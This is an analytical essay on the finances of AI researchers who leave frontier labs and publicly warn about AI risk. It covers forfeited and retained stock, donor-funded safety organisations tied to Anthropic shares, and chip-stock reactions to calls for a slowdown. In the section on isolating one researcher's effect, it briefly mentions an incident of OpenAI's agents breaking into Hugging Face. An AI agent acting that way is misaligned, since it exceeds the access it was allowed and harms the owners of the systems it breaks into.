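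Some existing donors also depend on Anthropic's success. Moskovitz was an early investor, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't profit from it personally. Kokotajlo, who refused to let his OpenAI stock keep him quiet, now works for the AI Futures Project. It gets most of its funding from one large individual donor and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

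Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the value of the companies it scrutinises. When Anthropic's shares rise, donors who hold them have more to give, and safety organisations can hire more critics and pay them better. The link is loose, because donors can sell their shares early, give to other causes or keep their money for years. Coefficient raised over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than its founders, according to Tuna's conversation with Stanford PACS (2026). Nobody has published how much of that came from AI.

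A rise in the share price would also widen the pay gap, even though a boom makes paid work as a critic easier to find. Suppose the stock in the assumed lab package doubled to $2 million a year, and new donations allowed METR to raise a $250,000 salary by a fifth. The researcher at METR would earn $50,000 more, while someone still at the lab would earn $1 million more.

This arrangement gives critics mixed incentives. Someone whose salary comes from Anthropic stock gains nothing from a collapse in Anthropic's value, and a successful campaign to halt AI development would shrink the fortune that funds his salary. But one critic can hardly move the share price, and even Coxon's warning did not stop Anthropic's listing. The donors' opinions probably matter more to a critic than the value of their shares.

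Many of the new donors will be current or former Anthropic employees. They are likely to welcome the general warning that superintelligence could be catastrophic, since senior people at the company have repeated it in public. They may be less keen to fund someone who accuses their company of gambling with everyone's lives. A researcher who hoped for their support would do best to warn about AI without attacking Anthropic. Coxon attacked Anthropic too, and that part of his message is harder to explain as a bid for funding.

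Smith told Berger that some people regard Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger rejected the name, and said he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Coefficient does have personal as well as financial ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this proves that a grant has ever depended on sparing Anthropic criticism, but it does make a safety organisation's silence about Anthropic weaker evidence that the lab is behaving well.

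### Is alarm a paid profession?

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known case against paid critics in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea about the alliance behind bans on alcohol. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they could charge more when legal sellers had to close. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, while the bootleggers are mostly chief executives who want regulation to protect them from competitors.

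He then argued that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, including people who receive salaries or grants from universities, think tanks and activist groups to spread alarm. He wrote that AI safety had become a profession whose members "are paid to be doomers", and that the public should treat their statements accordingly.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has since catalogued dozens of organisations that work on extinction risk and depend on a handful of wealthy donors sympathetic to effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and took up AI risk early. Smith wrote that people in the industry who think fears about AI are overblown have targeted the funder Coefficient because of its links to the movement.

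These jobs, however, pay far less than the ones the researchers gave up. Barnes's $248,000 is about a fifth of the assumed lab package, and she could have earned more at Anthropic while still working on safety. Taking a pay cut of $950,000 a year would be a very poor way to profit from warning about AI. Andreessen's test also applies to him, because his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if strict regulation held them back.

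The reply only works for people who could have had a lab job. A young lawyer who leaves a government agency for a $154,000 fellowship on AI law may be getting a raise, and so may a philosopher or campaigner with no other offer close to what a safety organisation pays. Andreessen's argument is stronger against them than against Kokotajlo or Coxon, and it is wrong to assume that everyone in the field gave up millions.

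Even when a former lab researcher takes a pay cut to join a safety organisation, the cut is evidence only about his motives at the time. Three years later, he may have let his technical skills go stale, hired friends and built a reputation on a prediction. If he came to think the danger was small, saying so would put his salary and theirs at risk. By then, his judgement is affected by how his current job compares with whatever he could find after recanting, and a lab may no longer want to hire him. So as far as self-interest goes, his early warnings deserve more trust than his later ones.

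Some safety organisations have published results that did not help the case for alarm. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, when most people expected the tools to speed them up. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. A group that depended entirely on alarm for its funding would have withheld both results. These two cases were chosen because they are well known, and neither organisation said the danger had gone away. But they suggest that donors will tolerate unwelcome findings, at least about timing.

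Funding can also distort the debate without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose 100 researchers leave the labs, 20 of them very worried about extinction and 80 not. Donors who fear extinction offer jobs to the 20, who can then give interviews and write reports full time, while the 80 go to startups and say nothing about the subject. Each of the 20 is sincere, and each took a pay cut. A newspaper reader who hears only from them would conclude that nearly everyone who has worked in a lab is very worried. The pay cuts don't correct that impression, because they show what the 20 believe but not how many of their colleagues disagree.

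## Does stock kept from a former employer reward the warning?

A researcher who leaves a lab with vested stock still owns part of the company he warns about, so he gains or loses money if the warning moves the share price. Coxon forfeited his Anthropic grant but kept his shares in OpenAI, and in November 2026 a Stanford professor asked him why.

### The exchange at Stanford

Coxon spoke with the political scientist Rob Reich on 9 November during an hour-long event at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, listed on the institute's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page. Reich asked Coxon why he had kept his stake in OpenAI if he believed the technology could threaten humanity, and whether keeping it undermined his credibility.

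"I like money, bro," Coxon replied, according to NDTV. "I agree, it's blood money." Reich told him he could take the moral high ground, and when Coxon conceded that he could, Reich pointed out that he wasn't doing so. Coxon accepted that arguing for AI safety might be easier without the shares, and said he would donate the money if he thought that "would change anything". Reich suggested it might give him more moral credibility. Coxon agreed, but added that Reich "could also stop asking the question". He said "Yeah" when Reich called this a dodge.

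People on social media ridiculed Coxon. A few days later he pledged to donate the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any, The Standard reported. The newsletter writer Zvi covered the pledge on 19 November under the heading "If That's What It Takes". Coxon has not disclosed how many shares he holds. They could be worth a great deal, because investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that month and it planned to list in 2027.

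Forlini said in September that the lost stock shielded Coxon, but that point concerned only Anthropic's listing. So did Coxon's own remark to Axios about "juicing up" a valuation. Because Coxon holds OpenAI shares, he is open to a similar charge about OpenAI.

Coxon's warnings seem poorly suited to promoting OpenAI, even though someone who holds shares only in OpenAI might profit from damage to its rival, Anthropic. On the day Anthropic listed, Coxon stood outside its headquarters and told AFP that the company should refuse to do recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. If Anthropic alone refused, OpenAI would have one fewer competitor. But in the same interview Coxon called for political action to slow down all the companies, and he had accused both OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

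Reich's questions combined the moral objection that it is wrong to keep money from a company you consider reckless with the objection that the money gives you a reason to mislead people. Coxon conceded much of the moral objection in his "blood money" answer, but a man can be ashamed of the shares he owns and still describe the danger honestly. His answer is also slight evidence of his sincerity, because someone who likes money that much presumably minded losing his Anthropic grant.

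### Do warnings make AI companies more valuable?

The shares gave Coxon a reason to exaggerate only if warnings raise the share price, and critics of the industry often argue that they do. Brian Merchant, then a Los Angeles Times columnist, made this case in *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be* (2023). On this view, when a researcher says that AI could soon overpower humanity, listeners conclude that the products must already be extraordinary. Businesses hurry to buy them before their competitors do. Investors then raise their forecasts of the labs' revenue and pay more for the shares.

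The argument can hold even if the researcher intends none of this. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he could be right about his motives and still have advertised OpenAI. But the argument requires listeners to learn something new about the products. A customer who uses the models every day already knows what they can do, and a vague prediction about 2030 is little help to him in deciding whether to buy a subscription.

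The labs could also benefit from regulation, according to Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like. In his account, alarm leads to rules that the biggest labs help write. A safety audit costing $50 million, for example, would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a startup out of business. With fewer competitors, the big labs could charge more.

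Luria's argument depends on rules mild enough for the leading companies to tolerate. It applies to the licences and outside evaluators that executives tend to propose, but not to a ban on building more powerful models, which would stop the leading companies too.

The opposing view is that warnings lower valuations. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* explained how this works for Nvidia, whose yearly revenue rose from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion on demand for AI chips. A warning alarms the public and the labs' own staff, and then governments restrict development or the labs agree to slow down. The labs train fewer new models and need fewer chips, so investors expect lower sales and sell their Nvidia shares. President Trump also treats the warnings as hostile to the industry, and complained in September of a "SICK conspiracy"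 against AI and data centres.

A slowdown could affect the labs differently from their suppliers. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no "material slowdown" in growth. During a pause, a lab could keep selling its existing models while spending less on training, and might even make more profit for a year or two. Nvidia would lose orders for training chips. But investors value the labs mainly on what they expect future models to earn, so a long pause would hurt OpenAI's shareholders as well.

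At Stanford, Coxon said that the labs, as financial entities, want to go as fast as possible and give only "lip service" to caution so that their employees don't leave en masse. If he's right, an executive's warning helps the company keep its researchers, whatever its effect on sales. But the wish to keep staff can't explain why a researcher would warn after leaving.

### What happened to share prices

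The best available test came in September 2026, when several chief executives asked for a slower pace at almost the same time. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported him. AI shares fell when the markets reopened.

Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown* reported that Intel and AMD lost more than 4 percent in overnight trading and that a fund of memory-chip companies lost 5 percent. In Seoul on Monday, Samsung fell 3.8 percent and SK Hynix over 5 percent, and South Korea's main share index dropped 3.6 percent. In New York that day, Nvidia fell about 3 percent, AMD 4 percent and Intel 6 percent. Scott (2026), in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*, reported that chip stocks fell 5.9 percent in a single session.

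These falls suggest that calls to slow down hurt chip makers, at least for a day, and they count against the view that all talk of danger pushes up AI shares. But Merchant's argument was about companies that sell AI models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September. The closest substitute was SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns part of OpenAI, and its shares fell 11 percent.

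At the same time, Altman told Fortune that this was an "ill-advised moment" for a stock-market listing and that OpenAI would not list in 2026. That alone gave SoftBank's shareholders reason to sell, since SoftBank would have to wait longer before it could easily sell its stake in OpenAI. Altman may have postponed the listing partly because of the alarm about AI, in which case the alarm hurt SoftBank indirectly. He may also have had ordinary commercial reasons.

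There was good news too. Anthropic reportedly disclosed a second consecutive profitable quarter on the Sunday, with revenue above $11.5 billion, and there were reports that Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion in it. Some chip stocks opened lower but recovered during the day. Investors who read past the headlines also had less to fear, because Amodei had stressed that he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

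AI shares fell much further in October, when Iren and Nebius, which both rent out computing power, lost 41 and 35 percent. NDTV Profit (2026) linked the pressure on AI stocks partly to Amodei's and Altman's comments, but by November investors had several other worries. Democratic gains in the midterm elections might hinder the building of data centres, and some AI companies had borrowed heavily. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also left, which raised doubts about Nvidia's role in financing the industry. Nebius fell more than 16 percent in one November day after publishing a weak forecast.

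Anthropic's record listing followed in November, at a price 41 percent above what private investors had paid in May. The company's revenue had grown very fast, which would have raised the price without any warnings. Its leaders had also spent those months talking about catastrophe, so someone who thinks warnings sell AI could point to the rise.

Someone who thinks warnings lower valuations could point instead to the earlier talk of $2 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* reported that by October some investors were considering about $1.5 trillion, which was close to the final figure. The 25 percent difference may reflect fears of regulation, the general fall in AI shares, or an overly optimistic early estimate.

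So the listing settles little, but it does show that warnings from many people inside the industry don't necessarily scare investors away. Investors paid a record sum to buy shares in the company whose chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down.

### Why one researcher's effect is hard to isolate

Economists' standard method for this kind of question is the event study. They estimate how much a share's price would normally have changed on a given day, usually from how the whole market moved, and subtract this from the actual change to get the abnormal return. They then check whether the abnormal return is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation. Nobody appears to have published such a study of warnings by departing AI researchers. The press reports from September give the raw price changes and the reporters' explanations for them.

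Suppose Nvidia's shares typically make abnormal moves of about 2 percent a day, up or down. A one-day change would then have to reach almost 4 percent to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Nvidia's 3 percent fall on 14 September would not meet that standard even if the market as a whole was flat that day, because changes at least that large would occur by chance on about one trading day in eight. The simultaneous falls at many chip companies are more convincing, although those shares tend to move together anyway.

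A single researcher probably affects share prices much less than several chief executives do, because Amodei and Altman can slow their companies down, while Coxon could only ask them to. If a researcher's warning moved a share price by 0.5 percent, an economist would need to average about 60 warnings to detect the effect against the same daily noise. But Fortune counted only about five notable resignations and mass statements since 2023.

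Other events around the same time also make it hard to tell how much Coxon's post contributed to the losses on 14 September. The post spread widely partly because people were already anxious about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, as Forlini noted, and that incident gave investors a separate reason to expect regulation. In the same week as Coxon's post, OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, published his own concerns about humanity's future. OpenAI executives had also suggested a voluntary slowdown before Amodei's essay. Coxon's 150 million views may have pushed Amodei to publish, in which case some of the losses trace back to Coxon, but Amodei may have been working on the 4,000-word essay for weeks.

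An event study of OpenAI, the company whose shares Coxon holds, is close to impossible. A private company's share price becomes visible only when somebody buys shares, usually in a funding round months after the last one. By then the company has released new models and signed new customers, so nobody can say what the price would have been without one former employee's warning.

Even Anthropic's daily share price since the listing is too erratic to help much. According to figures in Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), it fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November and was more than 10 percent higher three days later. A swing that large would easily hide a 5 percent effect from a warning.

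### What the warning is worth on a $2 million stake

Nobody knows the size of Coxon's stake, so this example assumes a former OpenAI researcher with $2 million in shares, about what Kokotajlo had in 2024. If his warning moved the price by 5 percent, he would gain or lose $100,000. The table shows this effect and two smaller ones, with the change each would require in OpenAI's total value, based on its November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

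| Effect of the warning on the price | Gain or loss on $2 million | Change in OpenAI's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1.25 billion |
| 1% | $20,000 | $12.5 billion |
| 5% | $100,000 | $62.5 billion |

A 5 percent effect is hard to believe, because one person's post would have to raise or lower the company's value by $62.5 billion. Even the 0.1 percent effect, which would earn or cost him $2,000, implies a change of more than a billion dollars.

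The $2 million stake is twenty times as large as the biggest gain in the table, but he owns it whether he speaks or not. A colleague who resigned on the same day with the same shares and said nothing would also have $2 million, so the stake can't be a reward for the warning. People who cite its whole value as his motive for speaking are therefore mistaken. He doesn't sacrifice the stake by speaking either, unless the company can take it back to punish criticism, as OpenAI's exit terms allowed when Kokotajlo left.

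He also has to guess whether the warning will push the price up or down. If he thinks a 5 percent rise and a 5 percent fall are equally likely, his expected gain is zero. The hypothetical Coxon gave up $500,000 by leaving Anthropic two months before his first stock vested. His warning would have to raise the value of a $2 million OpenAI stake by 25 percent to make up for that.

The stake matters more if his campaign succeeds. Aschenbrenner predicted in his November letter that heavy restrictions would cut Anthropic's revenue by about two-thirds. If strict regulation cut OpenAI's value by the same share, a $2 million stake would lose about $1.3 million. But one researcher only slightly changes the odds of such a law. If he raised them by one percentage point, which is a generous estimate, his expected loss would be $13,000. That gives him a small financial reason to keep quiet, which slightly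 favours the view that a shareholder who calls for strict limits speaks against his interest.

Coxon's shares could still influence him in ways these sums don't measure. A man with most of his savings in OpenAI may find it easier to believe in solutions that let the company survive. He might campaign for better testing instead of a ban. Coxon's positions show little sign of this, since he wants governments to slow the labs down.

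### Selling, donating and pledging

The simplest way to end a financial interest in the share price is to sell the shares. Selling would have answered the worry that Coxon might exaggerate for profit, but not Reich's moral objection, because Coxon would still have had the "blood money". Coxon may not have been able to sell anyway, since Andrew Ho said he couldn't sell his own OpenAI shares until after a listing.

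If OpenAI allowed the transfer, donating the shares at once would end both Coxon's financial interest and the wealth he holds in them. A pledge changes less, because he still owns the shares until he sells them and could change his mind until he hands over the money. Anthropic's founders have made a similar pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes that pledge as voluntary and revocable. Nothing suggests that Coxon's is more binding. Because he named no recipients and no amount, outsiders would also struggle to check whether he had kept it.

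Breaking the pledge would still damage his reputation, since millions of people have heard of him and journalists are likely to ask about the money when OpenAI goes public. He may also have made an earlier commitment. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) includes him in its coverage of Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least a tenth of their earnings, though this may be a reference to his November pledge. If he had already joined, he had arguably already promised a tenth of the proceeds, and the new pledge covers the rest.

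We can't infer much from his pledge about why he issued his warning in September. He made the pledge two months later, after strangers had mocked him for keeping the shares, and only days after he told Reich that donating would change nothing. Perhaps Reich persuaded him that it would make his arguments more credible, or perhaps he wanted the mockery to stop. Either way, he was giving up money for the sake of his reputation or his cause.

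Still, the pledge means that speaking out may cost Coxon his whole OpenAI stake. If he had resigned quietly, no professor would have questioned him about it in front of an audience, and he could have kept the money without anyone noticing. He could hardly have foreseen this on 8 September, so almost none of it counts as a sacrifice he made knowingly. Researchers who warn after him can foresee it, which gives those with valuable stock one more reason to stay silent.

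If Coxon keeps his promise, a higher OpenAI share price will enrich the organisations he supports instead of him. On a $2 million stake, a 5 percent rise would bring them an extra $100,000. He cares about their work, so he would still have some reason to want the price to rise. Safety organisations already depend on donors with shares in the labs, and his gift would add slightly to that dependence.

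He could also benefit personally. If the money went to a nonprofit that then hired him, $2 million would pay him $250,000 a year for eight years. He could avoid this by naming recipients he will never work for, and by promising to sell on the first day he is allowed to, whatever the price. Giving the money to a malaria charity would separate it entirely from his career and his cause, but it would then do nothing about the danger he resigned over.

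## Do the costs exceed the rewards?

A researcher who worries about AI can stay at the lab and keep quiet, stay and warn, leave quietly, or leave and warn. Each loss or gain is a difference between two of these options, so whether warning leaves the researcher better or worse off depends on which two a listener compares.

### Four options and two costs

Suppose a researcher earns $1.2 million a year at a lab, as assumed earlier, and could earn $250,000 at a nonprofit safety organisation. If she warns while still employed, there is a 10% chance that the lab fires her at once and she takes the nonprofit job. If she warns after leaving, she has the $3,000 expected legal cost and the $21,000 expected book income estimated earlier. The table shows her expected income over four years, ignoring tax and changes in the share price.

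| Option | Expected income over four years |
|---|---|
| Stay and keep quiet | $4.8 million |
| Stay and warn | $4.42 million |
| Leave quietly for the nonprofit | $1 million |
| Leave for the nonprofit and warn | $1.018 million |

Leaving quietly instead of staying quietly loses her $3.8 million, which is the cost of leaving. The cost of speaking is whatever she loses by also giving a warning when she leaves. In this case the warning gains her $18,000 on average, because the expected income from a small chance of a book contract exceeds the expected loss from a small risk of a lawsuit.

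The two costs always add up to the difference between staying quietly and leaving with a warning, about $3.78 million in this example, which is a fair measure of everything she gave up. But if she would have resigned anyway, she would have lost the $3.8 million even if she had said nothing, and it would be wrong to report that she gave it up to warn the world.

Under the odds used earlier, a researcher who hopes to join another lab has a 92% chance of an offer if she leaves quietly and a 67% chance if she warns. If a lab job is worth $3.8 million more to her than the nonprofit one, leaving quietly costs her about $300,000 on average, and warning costs her another $950,000. In total, she gives up about a third as much as the researcher who goes straight to the nonprofit, but her warning is far more clearly against her interest because it causes most of her loss.

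Warning from inside the lab also costs more than warning after a move to the nonprofit, $380,000 in the example, because the employee still has a lab income to lose. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added that the company had no plan yet. That is awkward for an employee to say in public, and he said it without getting the credit people give for resigning. The 10% risk of dismissal is a guess, though, and probably too high for a senior person at a company that tolerates such remarks.

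Sometimes a researcher has to leave in order to speak. If she would have stayed with permission to publish, the whole $3.8 million can count as a cost of her warning. Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate (Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*).

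It seems Kokotajlo would have left OpenAI whether or not he planned to criticise it. He told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving before the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Three directors focused on AGI safety then lost their seats, which "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He therefore gave up his salary and unvested stock mostly because he was leaving, whereas he put $2 million in vested stock at risk to stay free to criticise the company.

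### How likely must a large reward be?

The four-option table leaves out the small chance of becoming very rich. A reward R that arrives with probability p offsets a loss C when

p × R = C

A researcher who loses $5 million and has a 2% chance of success needs a payoff of $5 million ÷ 0.02, or $250 million, to break even. At a 10% chance she needs $50 million, and at 0.5% she needs $1 billion.

The $425,000 in book income estimated earlier would cover less than a tenth of her loss, even if she were certain to earn it. A successful hedge fund could cover the whole loss. A 1-in-180 chance of earning the $0.9 billion fee estimated earlier for Aschenbrenner's fund has an expected value of $5 million.

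The formula gives a much lower threshold for the decision to speak. The general warning had an expected legal cost of $3,000, so a 1-in-140 chance of the same $425,000 is enough to offset it. Ordinary rewards almost never cover the cost of leaving a frontier lab, but once a researcher has left the industry, those rewards can easily cover the cost of speaking. Speaking costs $950,000 for a researcher who wants another lab job, so a reward with a 2% chance would have to be $47.5 million to offset it.

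R should include only what the warning adds. The reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver left Google DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) mentions no warning from him. If a researcher of his standing did warn and then raised $1.1 billion, most of that money would probably have come without the warning. It would offset what he gave up by leaving, but it would be a poor explanation of why he spoke.

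If the reward takes five years to arrive and the researcher could have earned 7% a year on her $5 million, the required payoff rises from $250 million to about $350 million.

The formula also assumes that she cares only about the average result. Most people are more cautious with money they can't afford to lose. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of wealth brings the same increase in wellbeing. Suppose she has $6 million, including the $5 million at stake. If she leaves, she has a 98% chance of ending up with $1 million and a 2% chance of ending up with $251 million. Under this model, she would value that gamble the same as having $1.1 million for certain. She would leave for the money alone only if her chance of success were at least about 32%, which is the value of p that solves p × ln 251 = ln 6, with wealth measured in millions.

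So a 2% chance of $250 million would be a fair bet for a billionaire and a terrible one for her.

### The average result and the typical one

Suppose 100 people each lose $5 million by leaving and warning, and one of them also gains $1 billion. As a group they lose $500 million and gain $1 billion, so on average they are $5 million better off, but 99 of them are $5 million worse off.

If all 100 had the same chance beforehand, they all took the same gamble, so it would be unfair to call the winner a profiteer and the others martyrs. Each would have had a 1% chance of $1 billion, worth $10 million on average, against a loss of $5 million. Someone who didn't mind risk could have taken that gamble purely out of greed and still ended up among the 99 who lost.

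Real researchers don't have equal chances of making a billion dollars. Someone who leaves to start a fund with wealthy backers has some chance, but someone who leaves for a nonprofit salary has almost none. It makes little sense to count another researcher's fund as part of the nonprofit researcher's expected reward.

Aschenbrenner's results show how much one person can change the average. His fund had eight employees at its peak, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder. If the fund charges a fifth of its profits and he gets an eighth of that fee, his share would have been worth about $550 million at the end of June 2026 and $112 million at the end of September. In a group made up of him and 25 researchers who each gave up $3.8 million, the average gain would have been $17.5 million in June and about $0.7 million in September, while the other 25 would each have been down $3.8 million on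 both dates.

His true share is not public, and it could be much larger because he founded the fund. If it was under $95 million, the group lost money on average, so whether AI warnings have paid on average may depend on his finances.

### Five people compared

The table applies the account to the five people whose departures raise the most different questions. "Unknown" means no public number or document has turned up.

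| Person | Stock lost | Stock kept | Legal risk of the warning | Later income | Was the reward foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Entire Anthropic grant, size unknown | OpenAI shares, size unknown, since pledged to charity | Low, as he revealed no secrets; exit terms unknown | Unknown; plans nonprofit work | Some attention was, but not 150 million views |
| Kokotajlo | Unvested stock, amount unknown | About $2 million, which he had expected to lose | Confidentiality terms only, because he refused the exit agreement | At most about $154,000 from his nonprofit in 2024; later pay unknown | Mostly not; *AI 2027* came a year later |
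| Aschenbrenner | Unknown; OpenAI fired him | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI had accused him of a leak | Unknown, but probably very large | Partly; he unveiled the fund at about the time of the essay |
| Hinton | Unknown, probably little | Unknown, presumably most of what he earned | Probably low; exit terms unknown | Unknown | Attention was, as he was already famous |
| Hitzig | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A large readership was, but not much pay |

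Kokotajlo is the only one of the five with dollar figures for his own stock and pay, and even his are incomplete, so nobody can fully weigh costs against rewards for any of them. The five can still be compared by the choice each person faced and the kind of loss it involved.

Kokotajlo has the best claim to have risked a large sum for the right to speak. Coxon's known loss came from leaving rather than from speaking. If his grant was like the hypothetical one, he gave up $500,000 by not waiting two more months to leave. A one-in-twenty chance of a reward would have made up for that only if the reward was at least $10 million, and he had no obvious way to earn that much from a nonprofit job.

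OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, so his choice was whether to publish afterward, and he almost certainly gained more than he lost by publishing. Hinton probably gave up little by leaving, relative to what he already had, and he had little need of anything he could gain. Too little is known about Hitzig's case to guess whether her costs exceeded her rewards. After two years at OpenAI she had probably vested some stock, and she may also have given some up by leaving.

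The only evidence on Hinton's stock is Axios's presumption that people who left Google earlier had vested theirs. Journalists asked Coxon about his equity within a day. The table would have fewer gaps if they asked every departing researcher the same questions.

### The leavers nobody hears about

These five are a poor sample of the people who leave. Fortune (2025) reported in mid-2025 that 20% of the employees Anthropic had hired over the previous two years had left, as had 33% of those OpenAI had hired. Very few of these departures were reported in the news.

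Even among safety specialists, most exits are quiet. According to Kokotajlo, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up", but he could not speak to all their reasons. Goldman's article names eleven others who left and reports public criticism from two of them, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Saunders and Kokotajlo had written to a California state senator that OpenAI's complaints about the senator's AI safety bill did not seem to be in good faith. Some of the other nine may have shared Kokotajlo's fears, but they may also have wanted a rest or a bigger grant elsewhere.

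Exit contracts also kept some people silent. Before OpenAI dropped its old exit terms, most departing employees gave in and signed them, according to the Vox reporting quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Their silence therefore doesn't show that they left contented.

People who warn and get no attention are missing too. Suppose 50 researchers leave and warn, five become famous, and one of those five becomes rich. A newspaper reader who knows only the five would think that one in five got rich, when the true rate is one in 50. The reader would therefore badly overestimate the financial temptation to warn. If warning loses a researcher $5 million, a one-in-five chance of getting rich breaks even with a payoff of $25 million, but a one-in-50 chance requires $250 million.

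The press can also exaggerate the sacrifice, since forfeited equity makes a better story than vested equity. Safety researchers who leave OpenAI tend to move to Anthropic, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of how the leading labs developed, and many of them presumably still earn a lab's pay. Anyone who assumes that worried researchers typically leave for nonprofits will overestimate what leaving costs them.

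A dataset that followed everyone who left, whether or not they said anything, would solve much of this. The closest one, which the British data company Zeki Data compiled from public information in August 2026, covers 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan gives no breakdown of the other 40%, which would include anyone who went to a nonprofit, a university or a startup.

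Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so it could miss some of the most prominent people who left. It may also undercount the staff it does cover. Nothing in Nolan's report suggests that the company recorded who warned publicly, how much stock they forfeited or what they earned later.

Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between January 2025 and 28 August 2026, all directly from one lab to another. That excludes Sharma's departure for poetry and Kokotajlo's move to a nonprofit, which also fell outside those dates. A tracker called Exodus covers more than 240 moves involving over 80 companies. Its creator wrote on HN Showcase that he started it, using AI to do the tracking, after noticing how often people left a lab and soon got funding for a startup. Because it started from that pattern, the list probably includes too many successes.

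The most useful data on this question may be *Former Frontier AI Lab Employees*, a list sold to companies that want to contact such people. It has more than 2,600 records, which give the current employer and role of former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Mistral and Cohere. Economists could take everyone on it who left in a given year, search for public warnings, and compare the later jobs of people who warned with the jobs of similar colleagues who didn't. Dey and colleagues did something like this for fraud whistleblowers.

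Such a study would still include few people who had warned. If 1% of the 2,600 had, that would be 26 people. Suppose 60% of those who left quietly had gone to another lab, but only 40% of the 26 had. That large difference would only just be distinguishable from chance. It also wouldn't prove that labs had turned away people who warned, because people who think the labs are reckless are less likely to apply.

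The economists would also have to decide what counts as a warning. Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells in the same week of February 2026 that Hitzig and Sharma resigned. Ba wrote that 2026 would be "the busiest (and most consequential) year for the future of our species." Tech Brew (2026) included both men in an article about departures that pointed to an ethical problem in the industry, though it noted that Elon Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. Readers could interpret Ba's sentence as a warning or as excitement.

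### Gains and losses without a price

Speaking out affects more than a researcher's finances. Coxon got as much attention as campaigners spend years trying to get, and it seems to have worn him out. The AFP reporter who met him in November wrote that the media storm had taken a toll and that he sometimes stared into space. Coxon said he felt "fine" and was more scared about the state of the world than troubled by the turbulence in his own life, according to The Standard.

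Attention can be a reward or a burden, depending on the person. Kokotajlo was a bit scared of it before he had any. A researcher who wants to change the law might put up with months of interviews to get one hearing in Congress, while a shy researcher might pay to avoid the interviews. Harassment would be a burden for almost anyone. The AFP interview mentions only ridicule, but people who receive threats may not want to publicise them.

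Approval is just as hard to add up, and employees who stay get it too. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on "what the majority thinks" and on people's incentives. An employee who keeps quiet retains the good opinion of the colleagues she sees every day. If she leaves and warns, she may lose their good opinion and gain that of strangers, which could mean less to her even if there are millions of them.

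Approval can occasionally bring financial support. When Kokotajlo wrote online about the equity he expected to lose, one reader suggested raising funds to replace a substantial part of it. He hadn't known that anyone would offer, so the suggestion can't have influenced his decision. But if donors routinely compensated people who refused such agreements, later researchers could expect to lose less money by refusing.

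Economists sometimes put a price on harms such as ridicule by asking how much money people would accept to endure them. Suppose Coxon would have demanded $200,000 to endure the ridicule he received. That figure would depend on his savings, since a poorer man might accept $20,000 for the same treatment. It would also depend on when they asked him. In September he had little idea how large the reaction would be, and by November he had been through it and doubted that leaving was right.

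Another method is to infer the rewards of leaving from the choice to leave. If a researcher knowingly gives up $500,000 by leaving two months early, the rewards must have been worth at least $500,000 to her in total. This method doesn't show how much each reward contributed. Relief of conscience might account for nearly all of the total, or she might have been too exhausted to face another two months.

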